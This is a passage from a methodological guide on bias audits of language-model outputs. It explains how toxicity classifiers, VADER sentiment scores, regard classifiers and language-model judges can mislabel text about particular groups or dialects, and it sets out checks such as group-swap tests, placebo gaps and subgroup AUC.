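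Later studies have compared classifiers with language-model judges. *Decoding Biases* (Kumar, Sahay et al., 2024) gave six models about 500 provocative prompts, each in a male and a female version. Perspective's average toxicity score was higher for the female versions with all six models, but never by more than 0.01. A GPT-4o judge that rated gender bias gave the female versions a higher average for two models and the male versions a higher average for three, with one tie. Both results can be right, because a reply can be biased without being toxic. The human ratings do little to resolve the difference, because annotators agreed only slightly with one another (kappas between 0.01 and 0.20).

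A finding can also change when a different model does the rating. In *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 wrote short speeches telling patients their diagnosis, and both models then rated the speeches for empathy. With GPT-4o as the rater, speeches to children and older adults scored significantly higher than speeches to middle-aged patients. With Claude as the rater, the difference was not significant. The raters may still agree about age, since a real difference can miss significance by chance. But their scores correlated at less than 0.5, so a finding from one should be checked with the other, and preferably with people.

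### An effect that was absent from the human labels

The clearest demonstration with a large human-labelled dataset concerns comments that people wrote. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used the 448,000 news-site comments in the Civil Comments collection. Perspective was 92% accurate on these comments, but its errors correlated with the disclosure of racial or ethnic identity. Usually up to ten annotators had labelled each comment, and the researchers used the majority label as the reference.

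The researchers then used a regression that also included identity disclosure to test whether toxic comments receive more or fewer likes. They found a small negative relationship between toxicity and likes with Perspective's labels, but no detectable relationship with the human labels, which served as the reference.

The errors could also hide an effect. In a second regression, TeBlunthuis and colleagues predicted identity disclosure from likes and toxicity. With Perspective's labels, toxicity seemed to account for the link between likes and disclosure, so a researcher might have wrongly rejected a direct link.

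This is strong evidence that an accurate classifier can change a conclusion, because the human labels cover every comment and sampling error is small. It is weaker evidence about bias audits, because the false effect concerned likes, not a gap between social groups, and the texts were not written by a language model. Perspective was also scoring the kind of text Jigsaw built it for, so its errors on model outputs could well be larger.

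### Audits that compared the automated result with people's judgement

Human raters seem to confirm changes in overall toxicity more often than differences between groups. Esiobu and colleagues tested several techniques for reducing toxicity and bias, then had crowd workers rate the results. For GPT-2, both the classifier scores and the human ratings showed that one technique, self-debiasing, reduced negative portrayals overall. The classifier scores also showed less bias between groups, but the human ratings supported this less strongly. For BlenderBot 3, a much larger model, the automated measure of bias rose on four of five benchmarks after self-debiasing, while the human ratings suggested that bias had fallen.

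Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) gave ChatGPT models the same requests under different user names and had GPT-4o judge whether the differences between two responses reflected a harmful stereotype. Their paper, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, is one of the few to check its judge separately for each comparison between groups. In an early version, the researchers told the judge which response had gone to which group, and it labelled nearly any difference as harmful, often even after they swapped the groups. They reduced this over-sensitivity by hiding the groups and making the judge work out which response would stereotypically go to which group. Separately, they subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes, because random variation between responses can look like a stereotype.

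They then compared the revised judge with crowd workers, using a sample of 50 pairs of responses for gender and similar studies for race.

| Comparison | Correlation with people | Same direction as people |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

Human ratings therefore give good support to the gender results but little to the results for Hispanic names. The last column somewhat exaggerates the problem, because many pairs show almost no stereotype and their direction is close to arbitrary. Eloundou and colleagues concluded that judges from other companies did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. That is true for gender, but for Hispanic names the largest Llama model reached a correlation of 0.69, twice that of GPT-4o. A single overall figure for each judge would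 have hidden these differences between gender and Hispanic names.

Some recent automated findings have held up well. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for persuasive messages to men and to women. A GPT-4o judge rated the messages to women as warmer and more emotional, and the messages to men as more direct. Human annotators compared pairs of texts from only one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, and found the same difference. It also remained when the researchers used a different judge and when they replaced gendered words with neutral ones. The human comparison is better support than a high correlation on individual texts, because the annotators directly judged the difference between the groups.

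In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a person and a Claude Opus 4.8 judge each sorted 720 answers into "equal", "privileged" or "marginalized", according to the direction of any bias. The person chose "privileged" 232 times and "marginalized" 73 times, a difference of 22.1% of all answers. The judge chose them 232 and 78 times, a difference of 21.4%. The conclusion from the judge's labels therefore holds under the human labels on this sample, although the only human annotator was an author who knew the study's hypotheses.

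Large gaps are easier to confirm. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), models wrote debates on four topics, and three judge models identified which group had the stereotyped role. In debates about terrorism, Arabs had that role in 89% to 100% of cases. Two of the researchers read 500 debates across all topics and agreed with the judges' majority on 98.5% of them. Even if every error fell on one topic, the errors would affect only about 6% of that topic's debates, too few to explain the finding. Identifying who plays a role is also easier than deciding whether a remark is toxic.

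Subtler differences remain hard to check. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) tests ways of rewriting answers to reduce differences in how they portray people by gender and age. Rewrites that one judge scored higher did not always score higher with another, and the judges' scores correlated only weakly (0.21 to 0.35) with a human annotator's ratings of 160 pairs. When the annotator unknowingly rated eight of the pairs again, the ratings matched exactly only 54% of the time, which is too inconsistent to confirm or refute a small gap.

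Other audits report only how well the judge agrees with people overall. *AccessEval* (2025), which tests for disability bias, uses a judge whose scores correlated with human ratings at 0.84. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports correlations of 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was, based on 198 answers. Like kappa, an overall correlation can be high even when the judge's errors differ between groups. The second audit's sample is balanced enough across users' attributes that it could also be used to compare the gaps between groups in human and automated scores, though 198 answers would give only a rough estimate.

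The choice of readers can also change the result. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings by members of the targeted group with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than group members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. An audit that uses only outsiders may therefore find a model more toxic towards Black people, and less toxic towards Asian people, than an audit that uses members of those groups.

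### Which findings apply to current models

The figures from GPT-2, GPT-3 and DeepMind's 1.4-billion-parameter model should not be applied to current chatbots, because those older models only continued a text, while developers now train chatbots to avoid abuse. The growing share of false positives among flagged outputs is still relevant, and it should be a bigger problem for a current chatbot if it rarely writes anything toxic.

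The difference between dialects also appears in tools that auditors still use. *How AI Fails* (2025) ran toxic-bert, one of Unitary's Detoxify models, on samples of tweets and other text in AAE and standard American English.

Detoxify's average toxicity score was 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for standard English, and its average identity hate score was almost nine times as high for African American English. The paper treats this as proof of bias in the classifier. Some of the difference could come from the content, because the comparison used neither human labels nor pairs of texts with the same meaning. Still, a gap this large is a good reason to check Detoxify before using it to compare dialects.

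Language-model judges have this problem too. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, models labelled attacks on other groups as hate speech but classed identical sentences about women as "personal dislike" or a private grievance. One model missed 30 of the test sentences, 22 of them in this way. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that explicitly included sex did not reduce the gap. An audit that used such a judge would undercount hostility to women, and better instructions might not help.

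*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead researchers to a different statistical conclusion than human labels do. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology. Missed effects were more common than false ones and occurred in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on model size. Neither high accuracy nor careful prompting prevented wrong conclusions, and the risk was no lower on tasks where human annotators agreed. Newer judges may do better, as the close agreement with Opus 4.8 suggests.

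## Checking which texts a toxicity labeller over-flags

When a labeller flags harmless text about one group more often than harmless text about another, the cause is usually the texts and labels it was trained on, or a difference between those texts and the ones an auditor gives it. An auditor can check for each known cause, and most of the checks take little work compared with the audit itself.

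### Group names in the training data

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) investigated why an early Jigsaw classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

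About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic training comments and 0.5% of all training comments. If the training set had the same share of toxic comments as the test set, 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% / 0.5%). A classifier that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would then have been right more often than wrong. The same calculation for "black" gives 11%, barely above the overall 9.6%.

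To test this explanation, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms. A control version got the same number of random passages. The targeted passages reduced the variation in false-positive rates between terms by 29%, whereas the random ones increased it slightly. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused part of the bias, though most of the variation remained.

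The imbalance comes from how people write about these groups online, so it will probably recur in any training set collected from forums. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) released 1.8 million Civil Comments, of which 8% are toxic. Among the comments that mention gay or lesbian people, 28% are toxic. Jigsaw applied the same remedy to later versions of Perspective. Scores for short comments improved for most groups, but not for groups such as Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless text. A tool described as "debiased" may therefore be debiased for only some of the groups in an audit.

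### Dialect and the people who label it

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets labelled by crowd workers. It flagged 46.3% of the African American English (AAE) tweets that the workers had not called offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in White-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was still higher on AAE (94.3% against 87.5%) because the workers had called the great majority of the AAE tweets offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five sets of tweets, and all five classifiers tended to rate AAE as more abusive.

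Some of the over-flagging comes from the human labels. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether tweets could offend anyone. Without further information, the workers said yes to 42.5% of the tweets in African American English (AAE). The share fell to 33.1% when the researchers told workers the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the writer's likely race. A labeller that perfectly reproduced the labels given without this information would still over-flag AAE tweets compared with the other two sets of labels.

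Toxicity ratings also vary with annotators' beliefs. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this evidence. The original study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), also reports that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to these annotators' ratings than to those of others.

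If human readers wrongly call some harmless African American English (AAE) text toxic, the labeller's flags on that text count as correct when checked against their labels. The labeller's measured false-positive rate for AAE will then probably be too low.

### German, reclaimed slurs and replies to abuse

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with Perspective, then machine-translated them into English and scored them again. The median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. The drop is unlikely to come from translation softening insults, because the scores of Italian tweets hardly changed when the researchers translated them too. More than a tenth of Perspective's scores for tweets from German-speaking countries were one of just ten exact values, which suggests a fault in the model.

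Both medians are far below any usual threshold, so the share of texts flagged matters more to an auditor. Nogara and colleagues estimate that a moderation system using Perspective would remove about four times as many tweets in their original German as in English translation. An audit that used Perspective to compare a model's German and English outputs could therefore find a large gap even if the outputs were equally toxic.

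Members of a group may use a reclaimed slur among themselves, but it still offends when outsiders use it, and the text alone often doesn't show who is speaking. Sap and colleagues report that Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.90 to a friendly greeting in African American English (AAE) that contained a reclaimed slur, and 0.07 to "What's up, bro!" Ordinary slang can also raise the score. "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 0.95 and "I saw him yesterday" scored 0.06, although AAE speakers regard both as harmless.

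Counterspeech is text that answers or condemns abuse. It often names the group and quotes the insult, so a classifier that relies on those words will tend to flag it. The evidence for this is thinner, because *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* lists anti-racist text among the content that classifiers penalise but does not test it separately. I still expect the problem to matter for chatbots, because a refusal to write a racist joke is a kind of counterspeech. If prompts about one group draw more refusals, a labeller that flags refusals will produce a gap between groups.

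### From forum comments to model outputs

Jigsaw trained its classifiers on people's discussion comments, many of them short. In the Wikipedia data, toxic comments tended to be shorter than harmless ones, and Dixon and colleagues found that their classifier was sensitive to length. Borkan and colleagues found that Perspective's sixth version showed much less bias than its first on comments under 100 characters, but that bias on the full set changed little. Chatbot answers can be several paragraphs long, so the published improvements may not apply to them.

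Model outputs also repeat the prompt's subject more than forum comments do. A model asked about gay people will usually write "gay" in its answer, and the word was common among the flagged outputs of Welbl and colleagues' filtered model. For these reasons, an auditor should run every check below on text that resembles the outputs, preferably the outputs themselves.

### Swapping the group in harmless sentences

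A swap test holds a sentence fixed and changes only the group it mentions:

1. Write a few dozen harmless sentences with a slot for the group, in the style of the model's outputs. Dixon and colleagues used templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything".
2. Fill each slot with every group in the audit, using several terms per group, since "gay" and "homosexual" can get very different scores.
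3. Score the sentences and apply the audit's own threshold.
4. Compare the share flagged for each group. Every flag is a false positive.
5. Repeat with plainly toxic sentences, such as "I hate all [group]", to see whether the labeller misses more abuse of some groups.

Dixon and colleagues used about 50 terms to generate 77,000 sentences this way, half of them toxic. The test needs no new human labels, only a quick reading to confirm that each swap preserves the meaning. For example, many readers would judge "I am proud to be Black" and "I am proud to be white" differently, even though the sentences have the same form.

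Bland templates can miss over-flagging that appears in richer sentences. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) tested *unbiased toxic roberta*, a Detoxify model that Unitary had trained specifically to reduce such errors. In sentences of the form "They are [adjective]", only negative adjectives raised its toxicity score. When the sentence named a group, some of the model's categories also responded to neutral adjectives and occasionally to positive ones. A swap test should therefore vary the adjectives and verbs as well as the group.

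Borkan and colleagues found more bias on real comments than on templates, although the worst-affected groups were largely the same. In a stronger version of the test, an auditor takes outputs that people have judged harmless, changes the group each one mentions, and scores them again. To test for dialect, the auditor needs speakers of the dialect to rewrite whole texts.

### Scoring the prompt without the continuation

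If an auditor scores the prompt and the continuation together, the group's name in the prompt affects the result whatever the model writes. Jigsaw slides hosted by the conference organiser Data Council report a toxicity score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." If the first six words were the prompt and the model added only "starts today", an audit with a threshold of 0.5 would count that continuation as toxic.

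The auditor can first score every prompt by itself and compare the scores between groups. The model has written nothing yet, so any difference comes from the prompts or the labeller. The auditor can then add the same harmless ending to every prompt and score the complete sentences. If the share of sentences flagged differs between groups, scoring prompts and continuations together will include that difference in the audit's results.

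Subtracting the prompt's score afterwards is unreliable, because a classifier's score for a whole text isn't the sum of the scores of its parts. Scoring only the continuation is better, but the group's name can still affect the score if the continuation repeats it. Reporting the gap both with and without the prompt would at least show how much the prompt contributes.

### Counting false positives for each group

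Swap tests use artificial text, so they don't measure the labeller's false-positive rates on the outputs being audited. To estimate those rates, an auditor draws a random sample of outputs about each group, has people label them, and calculates the share of the outputs people judged harmless that the labeller flagged. Drawing only from high-scoring outputs would exaggerate the rates unless the auditor weighted the sample to compensate.

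The check needs a fairly large sample because false positives are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 1% and 4%, an auditor needs about 420 harmless outputs per group. For rates of 1% and 2%, the auditor needs about 2,300 per group. Harmless outputs are easy to find when toxicity is rare, since almost every randomly drawn output is harmless.

An easier first check uses text that is very likely to be harmless. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) takes tweets by members of the US House of Representatives that mention identities, assumes that none are toxic, and counts every flag as a false positive. That assumption is debatable for politicians' tweets. It is safer for Wikipedia articles. Dixon and colleagues had 1,000 passages from these articles labelled, and 99.5% were non-toxic. Neither source resembles a chatbot's answers, so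 a low false-positive rate on either is only weak evidence that the labeller will rarely over-flag those answers.

### Subgroup AUC and its variants

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a labeller gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. Borkan and colleagues define three versions of AUC for each group and call all texts outside the group the "background".

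| Measure | Toxic texts come from | Harmless texts come from | A low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | poor ranking within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the background | the group | false positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the group | the background | misses for the group |

The cross-group versions are needed because a labeller can rank texts well within every group and still score texts about some groups too high relative to others. On template sentences containing "homosexual", Perspective's first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43, meaning that harmless sentences with the word scored higher than toxic sentences about other groups more often than not. By the sixth version, the BPSN AUC had risen to 0.91.

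All three measures can still miss the errors that matter to an audit, because they depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmless texts about group A score between 0.1 and 0.3, harmless texts about group B are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and all toxic texts score above 0.7. Every toxic text scores higher than every harmless one, so all three AUCs equal 1 for both groups. But at a threshold of 0.5, the labeller would flag about half of the harmless texts about group B and none of those about group A.

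Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap, which detects such shifts. For harmless texts, it is one half minus the probability that a background text scores higher than one from the group, so zero means no overall shift. On the templates, Perspective's sixth version had a BPSN AUC of 1.0 for sentences containing "black" but an average equality gap of 0.32, so harmless sentences with that word scored higher than other harmless sentences in about 82% of pairs. Whether this shift produces false positives depends on the threshold.

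Retraining can make a labeller better at ranking comments by toxicity but increase its errors at a given threshold. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* describes a classifier trained with more weight on rare groups. For comments mentioning white people, BPSN AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88, but the share of harmless comments scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. The test set had only 276 comments mentioning white people, so these figures are uncertain. An auditor who counts flags should rely on false-positive rates at the audit's own threshold and use AUC mainly to compare candidate labellers. Calibration can also differ between groups, and AUC doesn't detect this.

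### Language models that over-flag "you"

Language models used as labellers also make errors, some of which are hard to predict. Yue and Vance (October 2026) compared language-model labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million news-site comments from the Civil Comments collection and found that the models over-flagged comments that address someone as "you". Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

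| False-positive rate | Comments without "you" | Comments with four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 12% | 51% |
| Detoxify | 3% | 8% |
| One human rater | 6% | 10% |

The counts include related words such as "your". For the human row, Yue and Vance compared one randomly chosen rater of each comment with the majority of the other raters. Detoxify's rate also roughly triples, but a gap in flagged rates depends on the percentage-point increase, which is only about 6 for Detoxify, compared with 39 for Haiku.

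Yue and Vance examined whether discussions become more toxic as replies accumulate. With each level of reply, the toxic share falls by 0.12 percentage points according to the crowd labels but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Among harmless comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain "you" or a related word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku's extra flags therefore become more common deeper in the thread.

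To test whether the pronouns caused the flags, Yue and Vance changed "you" to the third person in 24,116 comments (a 5% sample) and had Haiku label them again. This removed two thirds of the false rise. The reverse edit, from "they" to "you", made Haiku flag more harmless comments. No person judged the edited comments, so the result depends on the assumption that the edits did not change whether a comment was toxic.

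Rudeness that Haiku detected and the crowd missed seems unlikely to explain much, because the pattern was just as strong in comments where no rater had reported any kind of toxicity. In those comments, Haiku's false-positive rate rose from 8% when "you" did not appear to 43% when it appeared four or more times.

Yue and Vance tried three obvious remedies, and each made the false rise larger. They told Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, let it reason at length before answering, and showed it the comment each reply was responding to.

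People wrote all the news comments. In a separate set of 78,874 turns from conversations between people and chatbots, a single "you" made no difference to Haiku's false-positive rate, although Haiku flagged turns with three or more second-person words more often. An auditor of chatbot outputs should therefore not assume that this error is present, but it is worth testing for if the outputs for one group address the reader more often. This might happen when some prompts say "I am disabled" and others ask about disabled people in general.

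### A placebo check for two groups

Yue and Vance recompute the trend using only comments that people call non-toxic. A labeller whose false positives don't depend on depth should find no trend in these comments. A trend is therefore a warning about the labeller, much as a placebo that seems to work as well as the drug is a warning about the trial. Haiku's flags still rose by 1.02 points per level, compared with 0.01 for a single human rater.

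The same check works for a gap between two groups:

1. Draw outputs about groups A and B at random and have four people label each one.
2. Keep the outputs that the majority calls harmless.
3. Subtract the labeller's flagged rate for group A from its rate for group B. This is the placebo gap, and it should be close to zero.
4. Repeat the calculation with one randomly chosen reader in place of the labeller, using the majority of the other three as the reference label.

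If a labeller wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts about group A and 4% of those about group B, the placebo gap is 3 points. When 98% of the outputs about each group are harmless, these false positives add 2.94 points to the measured gap, which is the false-positive part of the gap decomposition. With 500 harmless outputs per group, the 95% confidence interval for the placebo gap would run from about 1.1 to 4.9 points, which excludes zero.

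An auditor can compare the labeller's placebo gap with one human reader's. If the reader's gap is near zero and the labeller's is 3 points, the labeller is responding to something that readers do not consider toxic. If both gaps are about 3 points, the outputs about group B probably contain more borderline text, and replacing the labeller may not help. The gaps could also match in this way because readers share a prejudice about a dialect.

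A placebo gap near zero does not show whether the labeller misses toxic outputs. Checking that requires the same comparison among outputs that people call toxic, and a random sample from a safe model may contain very few of them.

### Why a high correlation does not settle it

*AccessEval*, the disability benchmark, uses the language model Qwen2.5-72B as a judge to rate answers from 1 to 10 for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. It reports a correlation of 0.84 between the model's ratings and human ratings, with a p-value of 0.001. Under the usual test, these figures would imply only about eleven data points, though each could be an average over many answers.

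Even with thousands of ratings, a correlation this high does not rule out a penalty for one group. Suppose there are two equally large groups of answers, one of them about disability, and human ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points in each. If the judge's ratings equal the human ones plus random error with a standard deviation of 1.2, the correlation is 0.86. If the judge also takes half a point off every answer about disability, the correlation falls only to 0.85.

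That half point would greatly affect the benchmark's result. *AccessEval* counts an answer as worse when its score is at least 5% below that of the matching neutral answer, and 5% is at most half a point on a ten-point scale. Apart from random variation, the penalty would make every pair of equally good answers count as evidence of bias.

Yue and Vance compared seven language models, each set to flag about as many comments as the crowd did. Claude Sonnet agreed best with the crowd labels but produced the largest false rise in toxicity, while Gemma agreed less well and produced no detectable rise. Choosing by agreement would therefore have selected the wrong labeller, although agreement was a better guide across the full range of labellers they tested.

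*AccessEval* needs people to rate a sample of answers to both disability-related and neutral questions. An auditor could then subtract the human rating from the judge's rating for each answer and compare the average difference between the two kinds of question. A judge that was half a point too harsh on both kinds would leave the average gap in scores between them unchanged.

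## Checking a sentiment or regard score before using it

Auditors who compare sentiment between groups assume that a model treats a group worse if it writes more negatively about that group. The comparison fails if the tool scores the text incorrectly, and a more accurate tool would fix those errors. But the comparison can still fail when the scores are correct, because an account of a massacre is negative without being hostile to the victims.

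### Scoring a sentence by hand with VADER

Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built VADER's word list by collecting over 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations and having ten people rate each one, out of context, from −4 to 4. They kept about 7,500 that had a non-zero average rating and whose ratings did not vary too widely. "Great" has a value of 3.1, "good" 1.9, "okay" 0.9 and "horrible" −2.5.

VADER adds up the values of the listed words in a text, adjusts them by rules for grammar and emphasis, and scales the total to between −1 and 1, according to vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*. If the total is s, the formula is

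score = s / √(s² + 15)

Dhamala and colleagues use cut-offs of −0.5 for negative labels and 0.5 for positive labels, and call everything in between neutral. They chose both cut-offs using texts whose sentiment they already knew. A total word score of about −2.24 produces a negative label, so a single "horrible" is enough.

VADER labels the sentence "Yazidi families have rebuilt their homes since those horrible years" negative, though most readers would call it hopeful. Only "horrible" has a value in VADER's lexicon, so the total is −2.5 and the score is −2.5 / √21.25, or −0.54.

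"What the soldiers did to the Yazidis was horrible" also scores −0.54. This time the negative label is right, but the sentence condemns the soldiers. A sentence that called the Yazidis horrible would also score −0.54, and an audit that counts negative labels would treat all three sentences the same.

An auditor can look up any word in VADER's lexicon, which NLTK, a popular Python toolkit, reads from a plain text file. The group terms and first names in the prompts are worth checking, especially names that are also ordinary words, such as Joy, because they may have sentiment values.

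### How often people agreed with VADER

Hutto and Gilbert found that VADER classified the sentiment of tweets better than individual human raters did. VADER did much worse on the texts in the BOLD audit. Dhamala and colleagues had crowd workers label 1,960 texts about men and women, some from Wikipedia and the rest from language models, and compared the majority label for each text with VADER's.

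| Label | Share of VADER's labels that people confirmed | Share of people's labels that VADER matched |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 64% | 56% |
| Neutral | 87% | 89% |
| Negative | 46% | 53% |

VADER agreed with people on 80.6% of the texts, but a program that always answered "neutral" would have come close to that figure, because the published rates imply that people called about 76% of the texts neutral. VADER was wrong more often than right on the negative label, which matters most in a bias audit. Dhamala and colleagues still concluded that their automated measures approximate human judgement well.

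The same rates imply that VADER wrongly labelled about 3% of all texts as negative. In the full audit, it rated 6.9% of texts about men and 4.7% of texts about women as negative, a gap of 2.2 points. If the wrong labels were mainly on texts about men, they could account for most or all of that gap. The validation figures combine the two groups, so they can't show whether this happened.

### Trained classifiers and the names in a sentence

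A trained sentiment classifier learns from examples instead of looking words up in a list. Its developers give a neural network thousands of texts that people have labelled and adjust it until its answers match the labels. For a new text, it typically returns a probability for each label. It can learn from whole sentences that rebuilding after horrible years is good news, but it can also learn that certain names tend to appear in unhappy texts.

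In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a competition for this second habit. The systems predicted the strength of sentiment, or of an emotion such as fear, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each scored 8,640 short sentences, in sets that differed only in the person mentioned, such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "my dad".

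Depending on the task, 75% to 86% of the systems gave consistently higher scores to sentences about one gender. Of the 36 systems that predicted sentiment, 22 rated the sentences about women as more positive and 9 rated the sentences about men as more positive. Of the same 36, 29 rated sentences with European American names as more positive than those with African American names, and only 4 did the reverse.

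Most of these differences were small. Among systems with a consistent bias, the average difference was at most 0.03, although the largest for any single pair was 0.34. The race differences were even smaller, about 0.01 for sentiment. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged across twenty names on each side before comparing, which would hide any larger effects of individual names.

How much a shift of 0.03 matters depends on how the auditor summarises the scores. If the audit compares average scores, the gap between the averages includes the whole shift. If it counts negative labels, the shift changes only the labels of texts that score within 0.03 of the threshold, which may be few or many.

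Most of the systems without a significant difference were poor at predicting sentiment in tweets, so choosing the most accurate system would not have avoided the problem. These systems are old, and auditors should not use their figures to correct a current audit. The figures are still a good reason to run a term-swap test on any sentiment classifier before using it.

### Negative text that demeans nobody

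An accurate summary of Syria's civil war is negative, and so is a report on housing discrimination, but neither demeans the people it is about. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts about Syrians and 1,000 about Norwegians, and 20 texts in each set insult the group. Another 300 of the texts about Syrians describe the war, and another 20 of the texts about Norwegians describe a disaster. A perfect sentiment tool would label 32% of the first set and 4% of the second as negative, a gap of 28 points, even though insults are equally common in both.

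Human sentiment labels would show the same 28-point gap, so correcting the tool's errors would not change it. To find out what a sentiment gap reflects, an auditor can ask people whether the language in a sample of outputs about each group is negative, and whether the text makes the group look bad. If they find a much smaller gap in negative language than the tool did, the tool is scoring the text incorrectly. If they confirm that gap but find no difference in how bad the text makes each group look, sentiment is the wrong measure of hostility.

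Some auditors would still count the 28 points as bias, because a model that brings up war whenever someone mentions a Syrian reduces Syrians to the war. That is reasonable to measure, but an audit should report it as a finding about which topics the model brings up.

Stereotyped text can also score as positive, as AAVE written by models did, and an audit of negative sentiment would pass over it.

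### What regard measures

Sheng and colleagues designed regard to separate a text's tone from how it portrays a person. Annotators read sentences in which "XYZ" stood for the person and judged how each sentence would affect most people's regard for XYZ. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard, while "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard. Under the annotation instructions, "XYZ was murdered by a neighbor" has no effect on regard, because the murder happened to XYZ and doesn't reflect XYZ's character. By that rule, most of the war texts in the Syrian example would not count against the model.

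Sheng and colleagues collected human labels for both sentiment and regard, so their data contain both kinds of failure. For prompts about how respected someone was, the two sets of labels correlated at 0.95, so sentiment was a good substitute for regard. For prompts about occupations, the correlation was only 0.70, and better software could not raise it, because people made both judgements. VADER added its own errors, and its scores over both kinds of prompt correlated at 0.74 with human sentiment labels and at 0.61 with human regard labels.

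Sheng and colleagues trained and tested the regard classifier on very little data. Three annotators labelled each of 360 sentences written by language models, and the researchers kept the 302 on which a majority chose positive, negative or neutral. They used 212 for training, 60 for tuning and 30 for the final test. The classifier is a version of BERT, a neural network that had already learned general English from a large body of text. It was right about 78% to 79% of the time, but with only 30 test sentences, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 60% to 90%. It is probably lower on ordinary outputs, because the discarded sentences included those that annotators found mixed or nonsensical.

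The training sentences came from prompts about only six groups: women, men, and Black, white, gay and straight people. Dhamala and colleagues therefore used the classifier only for gender and for Black and white Americans. Esiobu and colleagues applied it to prompts with over 700 identity terms, such as "The Catholic grandmother worked as". Replacing the group's name with "XYZ" may help, but the training data probably includes few of the things people say against Catholics or disabled people. The classifier also hasn't been tested on long answers, since each training sample was at most one sentence.

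Regard scores can miss some stereotypes even when the labels are correct. The annotation instructions rate being a doctor as positive and working as a waitress as neutral. A model that made every man a doctor and every woman a waitress would therefore show no gap in negative regard, the rate that Esiobu and colleagues compare. An auditor who uses regard should also report the positive rate.

### Opposite answers from the same text

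The choice of measure can change which group appears worse off. Akyürek and colleagues compared average sentiment scores for GPT-2's text about women and men. On BOLD prompts, the women-to-men ratio was 1.03 with VADER, slightly favouring women, and 0.94 with a classifier based on DistilBERT, slightly favouring men. The disagreement was larger for GPT-3, and its direction depended on the prompts.

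| GPT-3 text, women to men | VADER | DistilBERT | Regard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD prompts | 1.19 to 1.27 | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Templates such as "The woman is the most" | 0.98 to 1.07 | 1.17 to 1.39 | 0.98 to 1.02 |

An auditor who used VADER on BOLD or DistilBERT on the templates would report that GPT-3 writes more positively about women. VADER on the templates and DistilBERT on BOLD show little difference, and regard scores show almost none on either set of prompts.

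The paper's footnote for the DistilBERT tool links to a version trained to answer questions, so it is unclear what produced the second column. Ratios also work poorly for VADER scores, which can be negative. For example, averages of 0.01 for women and −0.01 for men would give a meaningless ratio of −1. Subtracting one average from the other avoids this problem.

Dhamala and colleagues' results contain a similar conflict. The regard classifier rated a larger share of texts about men than about women as positive in all six of their text sources, while VADER scores showed no significant difference in positive texts. For GPT-2, the regard classifier also rated a larger share of texts about women as negative (33.0%, against 27.9% for men), but across all sources combined, VADER rated a larger share of texts about men as negative. Dhamala and colleagues had people check the sentiment labels but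 not the regard labels, so we can't use human ratings to decide which measure to believe.

### Language models as judges of sentiment and bias

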